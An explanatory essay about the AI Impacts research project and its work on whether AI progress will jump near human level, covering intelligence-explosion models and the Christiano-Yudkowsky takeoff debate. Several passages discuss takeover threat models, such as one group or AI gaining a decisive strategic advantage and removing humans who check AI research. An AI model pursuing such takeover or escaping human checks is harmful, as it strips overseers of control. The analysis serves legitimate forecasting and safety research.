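# AI Impacts and its research on historical discontinuities and analogies

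## AI Impacts and how it works

AI Impacts is a small research project that studies when human-level artificial intelligence might arrive, how suddenly, and with what effects on the world. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to the entry *AI Impacts (Organisation)* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The project is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Grace, who still leads the research, has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. The project mostly publishes web pages and blog posts rather than journal papers. Its best-known work is a collection of historical cases of sudden technological progress and a series of large surveys of AI researchers.

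AI Impacts was founded to study when AI will arrive, how fast it will progress near human level, and how much warning people will get. Its founding questions also covered AI's economic effects, which technical routes are plausible, whether such systems will tend to pursue particular goals, and whether choices made today can change the long-run outcome. It writes for AI researchers, philanthropists who fund them, and policy-makers. It started from a complaint that public discussion of these questions was fragmented and not very credible, and proposed to help by laying out the considerations, finding where people disagree, and gathering the available evidence.

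AI Impacts exists to understand the situation with AI, not to build AI systems or make them safe. Grace (2022), in *Why work at AI Impacts?*, distinguished "understanding the situation" from intervening in it, and likened the two to science and engineering. For example, trying to get AI companies to cooperate is intervening, while asking whether their cooperation would change how things turn out is trying to understand the situation.

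### The terms it uses

The question about speed has produced much of the project's original work, and that work needs a few terms.

A metric is a quantity that can be tracked over time, such as the energy an explosive releases per unit of weight. The trend is the path of the metric's past values, extended forward to predict later ones. A discontinuity is an abrupt jump above that path. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years earlier the new value arrived than the old trend predicted. Suppose the best battery improves by 2 units a year for several decades, and then a new design adds 52 units in a single year. The old trend would have supplied 2 of those units that year and taken another 25 years to supply the other 50, so the size of the discontinuity is 25 years.

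AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if a single step equals 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it equals 100 years or more. A discontinuity is robust if the new point clearly departs from a well-formed past trend, rather than from scattered points that many different lines could fit. The project's standard example is nuclear weapons, which AI Impacts (2015) estimated to equal about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the relative effectiveness of explosives.

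A figure like that compares a jump with the metric's own past, so it doesn't measure the jump's importance. A fairly modest improvement can produce an enormous number if the metric had barely moved for centuries, while a technology that transforms the economy through thirty years of steady progress produces no discontinuity.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People call a takeoff fast or slow based on its length and abruptness, but a takeoff can be short without being abrupt. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one because people often confuse the two. If some measure of AI systems' ability doubled every month, the takeoff would be very fast, but no single step would break the trend.

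The last term is the base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. Forecasters call that class the reference class, and they use the base rate as a starting estimate for a new case. A city that wants to know whether its new bridge will run over budget can begin with the share of past bridges that did, then adjust for whatever is unusual about this one. Grace's interest in old technologies follows the same logic. In its account of her work, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, explained that some people expect AI to advance with little warning because algorithms need no factories and so could, in principle, improve as quickly as someone has a good idea. If large jumps turn out to be rare across technologies in general, a forecaster should start by thinking a jump in AI unlikely, then ask whether a reason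 like that one is strong enough to change the estimate. If large jumps are common, the forecaster needs much less argument to expect one in AI. People disagree about whether explosives and batteries belong in the same reference class as AI.

### One page per question

AI Impacts tries to give each important question its own page. Ideally a page opens with a conclusion, followed by the reasoning for it, which often draws on the conclusions of other pages. Grace described the result as a set of trees. The root of a tree is a question that matters for decisions but that nobody can answer directly, such as how likely a sudden jump in AI progress is at around human level. The next level down asks whether discontinuities are common in technological trends, which history can help answer. Below that are questions that one person can settle with some reading, such as whether penicillin caused a sudden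 change in the trend of syphilis. The short pages on these narrower questions support the summary pages closer to the root.

This arrangement is meant to make disagreement easy. A reader who doubts the summary can go down the tree, find the step that looks wrong and dispute only that step. Grace wanted the basis of each conclusion to be clear enough for a non-expert to verify. The project also puts the figures from its studies of technological trends in public spreadsheets so that others can redo the calculations. On its website, AI Impacts promises to keep revising the pages and to mention outstanding disagreements in them. It also gives priority to publishing; Grace accepted that some research is better done in private, but said that such research was not their project.

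For years these pages shared a website with the blog, and people were confused about which were considered reference pages and which were one person's opinion. In early 2023 the staff moved every research page to a wiki. AI Impacts (2023) explained in its newsletter that spring that the pages had always worked like a wiki, and that making them one should show readers what they were looking at and make the pages more useful to readers and staff. The blog moved to Substack, a newsletter platform. Readers send corrections through a feedback form or in comments. The AI Impacts wiki sorts its pages into folders by topic (AI timelines, arguments for AI risk, trends in AI performance and so on), keeps old revisions, and has a tool that lists every page linking to a given page.

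That last tool matters because correcting a page near the leaves does not update the summary pages that depend on it. Somebody has to find those pages, reread them and decide whether their conclusions still hold. Software can find the links, but the rereading takes staff time, and the project has seldom had much of that. Grace admitted in 2022 that many of the trees were so incomplete that a visitor might not notice the structure.

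### From first pages to a team, and back

The titles of the AI Impacts blog posts from 2015 suggest the project's early interests. Several concern sudden progress ("The Biggest Technological Leaps", "Penicillin and syphilis", "Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?"). Others estimate the price of computer hardware as powerful as a human brain, or examine old surveys and predictions about AI. There was also a workshop with the economist Robin Hanson on a future with many competing AI systems. The project's grant application that year, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, described two lines of work. The first compared the brain with supercomputers using traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how many links in a network a machine can follow in a second. A figure for the brain could be used to estimate when equally capable hardware would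 exist. The second collected case studies of abrupt technological progress.

To collect examples faster, AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 to anyone who sent in a good example of discontinuous progress. *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) presented the offer as an experiment in research methods, on which John Salvatier collaborated with Grace. An entry needed only a paragraph of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B" and sources, which would probably have to include at least one series of measurements over time. The project would pay more for bigger jumps (ideally more than 20 times the normal annual progress), sharper jumps (ideally within a year) and broader metrics, such as a whole category of software rather than one version of one program. At the time, AI Impacts knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, which carry current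 without resistance at temperatures well above the previous record.

A second bounty paid $20 to $100 for cases of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years ahead. In the announcement, AI Impacts assessed two cases to show what would count. It considered Leo Szilard's secret 1934 patent on a nuclear chain reaction a reasonably good example, because the threat was new and secrecy was a fairly specific response to it. It considered the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, not a good example, because the dangers that worried them were immediate.

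Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported on the bounties for *Discover* magazine, and a large backlog of entries had built up by the time the offer closed in November 2016. The bounties were a cheap and sensible way to find examples of large discontinuities, but they could not have established a base rate alone because they paid only for examples of jumps. Estimating how often large discontinuities happen also requires counting the trends without one.

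The staff remained very small for most of the following years. In March 2022 the project had two full-time people, Grace and Rick Korzekwa, and its peak had been about seven people, in one summer. Stewart and Grace (2022) reported in December that the team had grown from two to seven full-time staff in a year, after a hiring round with more than 250 applicants, and that six interns had worked there over the summer. Korzekwa became director, while Grace became lead researcher and kept a veto over his decisions. The range of topics also widened. The same update mentions a new survey of machine learning experts, a database of prizes for inventions, an analysis of altitude records in manned flight, and a literature review on the cognitive abilities of honeybees, with another on ants planned.

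The larger team steadily produced work through 2023 on technologies that people had declined to use, the early campaign against antibiotic resistance, and what chaos theory implies for predictions about AI. It also ran another survey. After that there are fewer signs of activity. In April 2025 the most recent newsletter on the AI Impacts blog was from November 2023. AI Impacts' posts from 2024 include several on the history of environmentalism, a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, and a reanalysis of the 2023 survey. In October 2025 Grace (2025) published answers to common questions about the four surveys, all of which she had led.

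By late November 2026, the AI Impacts staff page listed one researcher (Grace) and two people in support roles, but no director. It also listed 18 past contributors, including Christiano, Korzekwa and all four researchers who joined in the 2022 expansion.

Money probably explains part of this rise and fall. The project began with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) estimated that this would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has since published six grants totaling about $1.5 million: three small ones between 2016 and 2020, $364,893 in 2022, and two in 2023, of $345,000 for a survey and $620,000 for general support over two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn among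 others, had given over $450,000 by July 2022, and Tallinn gave another $546,000 through it that December. In the same month Stewart and Grace put the project's reserves at about $662,000, or five to eight months of work, which implies spending of roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a month. They had also counted on a grant from the FTX Future Fund for the 2022 survey, but lost it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended $162,000, according to its grant page *AI Impacts* (2023), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed a further $179,000, with MIRI as the charity to receive it. Excluding the survey grant, the general support on record for 2023 would have kept the 2022 team going for about a year at most. AI Impacts does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers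 most but not all of the round. The newest figure is a recommendation, not a recorded payment, and comes from Lightcone Commons, a platform on which evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose ranking to follow. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), one evaluator put AI Impacts at $700,000 in the funded part of the list and declared a personal conflict of interest.

### The case for a few generalists, and what it costs

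Grace's March 2022 post gives the fullest explanation of why such a small group should take on such large questions. Readers should keep in mind that she wrote it to attract job applicants and as a personal view, not an official one, though she is also frank about the drawbacks.

She argued that one more person could do the most good by working to understand AI risk. She guessed, without measuring carefully, that ten to a hundred times as much labor goes into intervening in AI risk as into understanding it. Yet the right intervention depends on when advanced AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be, which nobody knows. If advanced AI is five years away, it makes sense to work with the organisations and kinds of system that exist now. If it is twenty years away, slower basic research and building up a field look better, and at a hundred years so does improving society's general institutions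 for handling risk. People could build systems, watch them fail and correct them during a takeoff that lasted decades, but not during one that was over before anyone noticed. So a year of one person's research might redirect many years of other people's work. Even a finding that AI is not very dangerous would be useful, because it would free many capable people to do something else.

She also thought that many questions had not been checked. People in the field repeated empirical claims that the evidence did not support, and the project had a written list of about a hundred things to investigate. Many of these did not need a specialist. A day's work and a rough calculation could clarify a good deal, and researchers could go deeper later if the results turned out to matter. Her own work had covered records of cotton exports in the 1700s, the design of computer hardware and the energy efficiency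 of albatrosses, and she described herself as not an expert on anything.

The argument for more research of this kind is stronger than the argument for doing it with a handful of generalists. Grace compared the field with climate science, where many specialists have worked for decades, and remarked that nobody there gave up after twenty hobbyists had thought about it for a bit. But that comparison counts against the small team as much as for it. If the problem needs that many specialists, two to seven people can at best find the places where a quick check overturns a common belief. They can do that well and still have to leave the harder cases, which require expert knowledge of a field, to others. Grace would probably not have disputed much of this, since she wrote that the project would welcome more expertise and hoped to grow to at least four people soon.

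The project's own pages show the drawbacks of its approach. The team planned to keep investigations short, but Grace conceded that it usually failed, and that a question tended to grow into a large cluster of pages before any of them went online. She called long projects "a failure mode, not a goal". Even easy work tended to draw people into details of details, which was slow and discouraging.

Finished pages then go out of date. The bounty page still mentions a large backlog of entries to check, though both offers closed in 2016 and its text dates from 2017. It also refers to two good examples of discontinuities and one moderate one, but lists only two examples. In October 2025, the AI Impacts donation page still described the project as not fully funded through 2023. These errors are harmless in themselves, but because the site's summary pages rest on the conclusions of other pages, readers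 have to check the date of each page before relying on it. Pages about current AI go out of date much faster than pages about older subjects such as penicillin.

The biggest drawback is that AI Impacts depends on very few people. Grace led all four surveys, and Pillay (2024) reported in *Katja Grace*, a profile for *TIME*, that she does not enjoy running them but continues because she thinks people would otherwise be more wrong about what AI researchers believe. Only one researcher remains on the staff page, so the upkeep of the wiki and any further surveys now depend largely on her time.

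## Arguments that AI progress will jump near human level

Much of AI Impacts' early work concerns the prediction that AI will improve gradually for years and then jump far ahead of people at about the point where it matches them. Those who expect a jump worry that nobody would have time to react. One group might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower everyone else, or the outcome might depend on how a single system behaves when its makers first switch it on.

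### The case for a jump

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who made the central argument in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion.

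The best-known later treatments are *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) summarize Yudkowsky's definition in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, an intelligence explosion happens when effort spent on improving thinking raises the returns on further such effort. Good's argument doesn't establish that this would happen. A machine that can design a slightly better machine may still lead to little overall improvement, because the gains could shrink with each round. If one round of redesign makes a system 10% better, the next 5% and the next 2.5%, and so on, the total gain is only about 20%. If every round gains at least as much as the one before, the process continues until some outside limit stops it.

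The case for a jump is strongest when a leap in ability starts a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Humans and chimpanzees differ little biologically, but only humans build rockets, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference somewhere near human level. AI researchers might cross the same gap with one good idea. Their system would then be better at AI research than they are, and it could rewrite its own software and run thousands of copies of itself on existing computers. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes older arguments in which all of this happens extremely fast inside a single "seed AI".

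### AI Impacts' verdict

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in February 2018, covers eleven arguments for a jump in progress around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI Impacts was not "convinced by any of the arguments" it had seen for putting the chance of a large discontinuity "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies". It described the arguments as uncompelling, "but not decisively so", and considered the matter "an open question", adding that the topic is controversial and that many thinkers disagree.

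The base rate came from a search for jumps of more than about ten years of progress, a lower threshold for "large" than the hundred years described earlier. AI Impacts had verified around five cases and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished the investigation. It counted only metrics that people naturally care about and try to improve. It excluded metrics that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a particular brand, because the first scooter is an infinite improvement but an uninformative one.

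Several of AI Impacts' answers rely on this base rate. AI Impacts argues that the reasoning must be wrong somewhere, because the same reasoning would predict jumps in many technologies, and jumps are rare. These answers are only as reliable as the base rate, which was still provisional in 2018.

### From apes to humans

Humans are far more successful than other apes in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them. If natural selection produced a sudden gain near human level, AI research might produce one too.

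AI Impacts answered that natural selection favored doing well physically and socially in the short term, never physics or rocket-building, and that by this standard humans may not be disproportionately better than their ancestors. A breeder who had selected for humanlike abilities all along could probably have produced a weaker form of them in an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain. AI Impacts also doubted that humans' advantage comes from individual intelligence. Much of it may come from language and other inventions that let a group build on what its members learn.

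This weakens the analogy a good deal, because AI developers do aim at useful abilities and can notice weak versions of them. But the analogy still has some force. Developers train language models largely to predict text, and the models gain many of their abilities as by-products, which resembles natural selection more than deliberate breeding. And if humans pulled ahead because they could share discoveries, AI systems might pull ahead once they can share discoveries well. AI Impacts accepted that the comparison could become compelling if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and that this explains human success.

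A related argument attributes the difference to brain size. Human brains are larger than those of other apes. Brain size also correlates with intelligence among people, and modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as coming up with new theories in physics. If the same holds for machines, adding hardware should make AI disproportionately better.

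AI Impacts replied that developers would notice that extra hardware was a bargain long before human level, and would already be using enormous amounts of it by then. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly. This answer has held up well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, so developers have not waited until they approached human level to add more.

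### One key algorithm

A technology that rests on one simple idea may arrive in a single step, and if it is valuable, the step will be large. Some people suspect that intelligence is like this, because it evolved fairly quickly and because the mental skills needed to play the board game Go might be most of what much other thinking needs. If nobody has found the key algorithm yet, its discovery could cause a jump. But if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, already is that algorithm, developers mainly need more hardware, which they normally acquire gradually.

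AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things and that discontinuities are rare, so simple inventions can't be very likely to cause them. This is one of its weaker answers, because AI Impacts hadn't checked whether simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones. It said it would find the argument for a jump compelling if they did and if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple.

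The way AI has advanced since then is better evidence. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score, Cunningham and colleagues note that each time training compute is multiplied by a given amount, ability has risen by a roughly constant amount, across many orders of magnitude. That fits the version of the argument in which developers already have the main idea and are scaling it up. Even an important new algorithm can bring only a modest improvement when first tried on a small scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. Someone could still find a better idea whose effects don't follow this pattern.

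AI Impacts had also heard that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. If so, similar systems might be likely to cause more jumps. AI Impacts replied that perhaps nobody had worked on that metric before, and that one jump amid progress in many areas would be weak evidence about the others. This reply is weak, because AI Impacts had not investigated the claim. It conceded that a real jump on a metric people had worked on would raise the base rate for AI and also suggest that the popular expectation of jumps had some basis. To settle this, someone would have to compare AlphaZero with a measured trend, which the ratings of Go programs make possible.

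### Many copies at once

One argument for a jump is that developers can copy an advanced system cheaply once they have built it, so a single AGI could soon become a vast number of AGIs. AI Impacts thought this argument rested on a confusion. It answered that nearly all products, especially software, cost much less to copy than to design, yet jumps do not appear everywhere. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Cheap copying can enlarge a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

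Another version of the argument is that developers need more computing power to search for a working design than to train one system, and more to train a system than to run it, so whoever succeeds will have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That would be equivalent to a workforce of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

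AI Impacts gave the same answer to this variant, and it still applies because the same hardware could run 20 million copies of the previous, slightly worse system. The answer works less well if "slightly worse" means nearly useless. Chan and colleagues remark that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a small improvement in each copy could matter a great deal, but the jump would then come from a threshold in the value of ability rather than from the copying.

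### Thresholds

Boats improve gradually, but one day a boat can reach the next island. Similarly, gradual technical progress in AI might lead to a sudden change in its economic value or its ability to take over the world.

AI Impacts replied that a product's performance can jump while its value for money barely changes. If a gun were a hundred times more useful firing at just over 500 meters per second than at just under, manufacturers whose guns fire at 100 meters per second would accept up to nearly a hundred times the cost to reach 500. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price. AI Impacts pointed to nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. It said it didn't know how well the evidence supported the theory in general.

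In the example, the speed of the gun does jump, and only its higher price keeps value for money steady. The theory therefore offers little reassurance to someone worried about what an AI system can do, however expensive the system is. It also requires people to see the threshold coming and be able to pay for progress toward it, which is plausible for a product but much less so for the ability to seize power. AI Impacts also has a better reply, which is that even if such thresholds were common, the argument gives no reason to expect an especially large one in AI.

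According to the human-competition argument, AI progress could jump near human level because humans dominate the world, so going from slightly worse than humans to slightly better could be a step unlike any other. AI Impacts answered that there is no single human level to pass. People vary widely in skill, and a machine that beats a given person at one task will lose to them at another, so machines overtake people gradually. This seems right for most work, but it would be wrong if the range of human skill were very narrow for some ability that matters everywhere. AI Impacts said it would reconsider in that case.

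Uneven skills could also produce a jump. To replace a person, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for all conditions might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists could suddenly become safer when such cars become common. AI Impacts answered that the same should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that large discontinuities are rare even though such replacements are not very rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with computer navigation.

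AI research has followed this pattern so far. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But AI Impacts conceded that people can't easily use some of a machine's strengths. For example, a computer that reacts quickly but drives unsafely can't make a human driver react faster. The same may be true in research, where a fast AI system has to wait for a person to check its work until the company decides that it no longer needs the person. Removing the person could matter more than the earlier changes.

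AI Impacts also considered whether AGI might "start high" on a metric where there had been no progress before, as the first airplane did when it was built about 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replied that any new ability important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump on older and broader metrics, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This reply partly succeeds, because it turns a claim about new metrics into a claim about ordinary discontinuities, which have a low base rate. AI Impacts acknowledged that it might not have properly examined how very new technologies affect very broad metrics.

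### The intelligence explosion

More new evidence has appeared on the feedback loop that Good described than on the other arguments. In 2018 AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Better computer chips, for example, have long helped engineers design better chips. Proponents therefore have to show that the loop in AI is exceptional. AI Impacts knew of no argument that did so, though it assumed that some existed. It said that a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop could make the case strong, as could quantitative models, based on current relationships, that imply very fast growth.

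AI Impacts noted that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could still feel like a jump to people living through it.

Ord worked out how extreme such growth could become if the rate at which an AI system's ability grows depends on the ability it already has. If the rate is proportional to ability, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. If the rate is proportional to ability raised to a power above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and ability in the model reaches infinity by a definite date. Recent economic models of AI often take this form.

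Real feedback comes in rounds, however, because developers must finish an improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proved that ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If the rounds take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and even a fixed gain per round is enough. But if every round takes at least a month, ability stays finite at every date, even if it roughly squares each round. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. That path could transform the world quickly without a sudden jump.

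### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues built the kind of model that AI Impacts had asked for. They looked for the conditions under which AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. In the model, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if the strengths of these three effects, multiplied together, exceed 1.

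They put the effect of research effort on efficiency at 1, because both seem to have tripled each year. For the effect of efficiency on capability they used 6.5, meaning AI gains about 6.5 ECI points whenever algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Nobody has properly measured how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. For the product of the three effects to exceed 1, this last one has to be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by around 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

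A rough estimate of the true figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect recent points have added more than earlier ones.

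The threshold is sensitive to assumptions about how much research effort improves AI software. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a value of 1, while Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. With those values in the formula, the threshold would fall to between 8% and 13%, a range that includes an estimate of 9%. The two groups define research effort differently, so this comparison can't establish that an explosion has begun, but it does make the gap between 9% and 15% look less reassuring. Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it.

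They also calculated what might happen after full automation, when AI does all the research. Their model is dA/dt = cA^(λ−β+1), where A is the quality of AI software, c is a constant, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the pace of progress reaches ten times today's in about a year and a half.

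A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ord notes that models of this kind usually assume it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. But lowering λ to 1, while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same, only lengthens the year and a half to about two years. More seriously, the ratio may not exceed 1. For two of the three subfields, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely extends below 1, and if the ratio is below 1, progress would slow down after full automation. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so Ho and Whitfill may be crediting better software with gains that came from more hardware.

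The calculation leaves out other obstacles. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot drive an explosion. A training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum for at least one kind of generation time. And no company has automated all of its research. Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

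Even a real acceleration could be partial or brief. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, and that the parts it improves least will limit overall progress. For instance, if the code that runs on a chip achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. They also think an acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in broader abilities.

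Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more divided.

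The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but much less useful for measuring how many people held each view. Field and colleagues did not choose people at random, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part. Company researchers see new systems early, but companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion to interviewees as self-sustaining, exponential growth in capabilities. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean that years of progress happen in months or less, which is a much stronger claim, and someone could easily accept one and reject the other.

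AI Impacts can no longer reply that it knows of no argument for an exceptional loop. Its wiki page was last edited in September 2023, before any of this work appeared. The new models give a specific reason to take an explosion seriously, and they identify measurements that would help show how likely one is. They do not show that one has started, and they would support a prediction of very fast growth, which need not involve a jump.

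Whether people would experience such growth as a jump depends partly on when companies release their models. At ten times today's pace, a company that released a new model every three months would add about two and a half years of progress, measured at today's rate, with each release. That is well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, although four such releases would deliver a decade of progress in one year. But companies may not release every model. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to make such models public. If a company kept its models to itself for a year at that pace and then released the latest one, the public would see ten years of progress at once, although the company's staff would have seen it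 in smaller steps.

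## The case for continuous progress

The best-known case for continuous progress in AI is *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts. In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in a chat, then debated Christiano directly. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

### A slightly worse system comes first

As quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the essay starts from the claim that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already change the world radically, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. The better AI would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, and its owner would face rivals with systems nearly as good.

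Competition for profit is supposed to prevent sudden jumps in AI capability. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised $5 billion to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and earned six months of enormous profits. Someone will build the weaker system first unless everyone overlooks the opportunity.

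A small team can make a big leap in a neglected field because nobody has tried the easy improvements. Christiano thought that people would see advanced AI coming and invest heavily, so few such opportunities would remain. Later in his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, he argued that the more people have searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better, and called this a very strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. He gave the same explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, saying that individual programmers had written the earlier Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He thought even that jump was worth only a few years of progress, though he said he didn't know the history in much detail.

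Christiano applied the same reasoning to the individual arguments for a jump. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Designers who want a fully general system will accept one that is slow and expensive, so the first general systems will be weak. By the time a company removes the last person from its research, that person will be adding only a little, so output won't jump when they leave. Christiano concluded that these arguments are consistent with continuous progress and so don't count against it. But a fact can be consistent with continuous progress and still count against it, if that fact is more likely when a jump is coming.

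Christiano also named conditions under which he would expect a jump. He thought a very abrupt takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. He would also move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

### How fast "slow" would be

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff" and stated it as a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would satisfy the prediction, since it would fall inside a four-year period in which output also doubled.

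At 3% growth a year, which Christiano used as the normal rate, output doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%. In a slow takeoff, output would grow at about six times the normal rate for at least four years, though the world might have no other warning.

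Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate. If successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years, output grows sixteenfold in 15 years and fourfold in the last three, which would leave people very little time to adjust.

The word "slow" is therefore misleading. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay critical of Christiano's reasoning about evolution, points out that his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is also gradual throughout, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Significantly superhuman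 systems follow within another year.

Christiano described slow takeoff as the view that AI will have a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems matter more. Yudkowsky considered this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big changes to come later. Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was counting from 2021.

Christiano did not claim to be certain. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

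### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate, and *Takeoff speeds* revisited some of his arguments. Hanson argued that broad abilities improve through many small innovations, most of them useful only in a narrow area. Since any one team makes only a few of them, it can't use a single insight to pull far ahead of the others.

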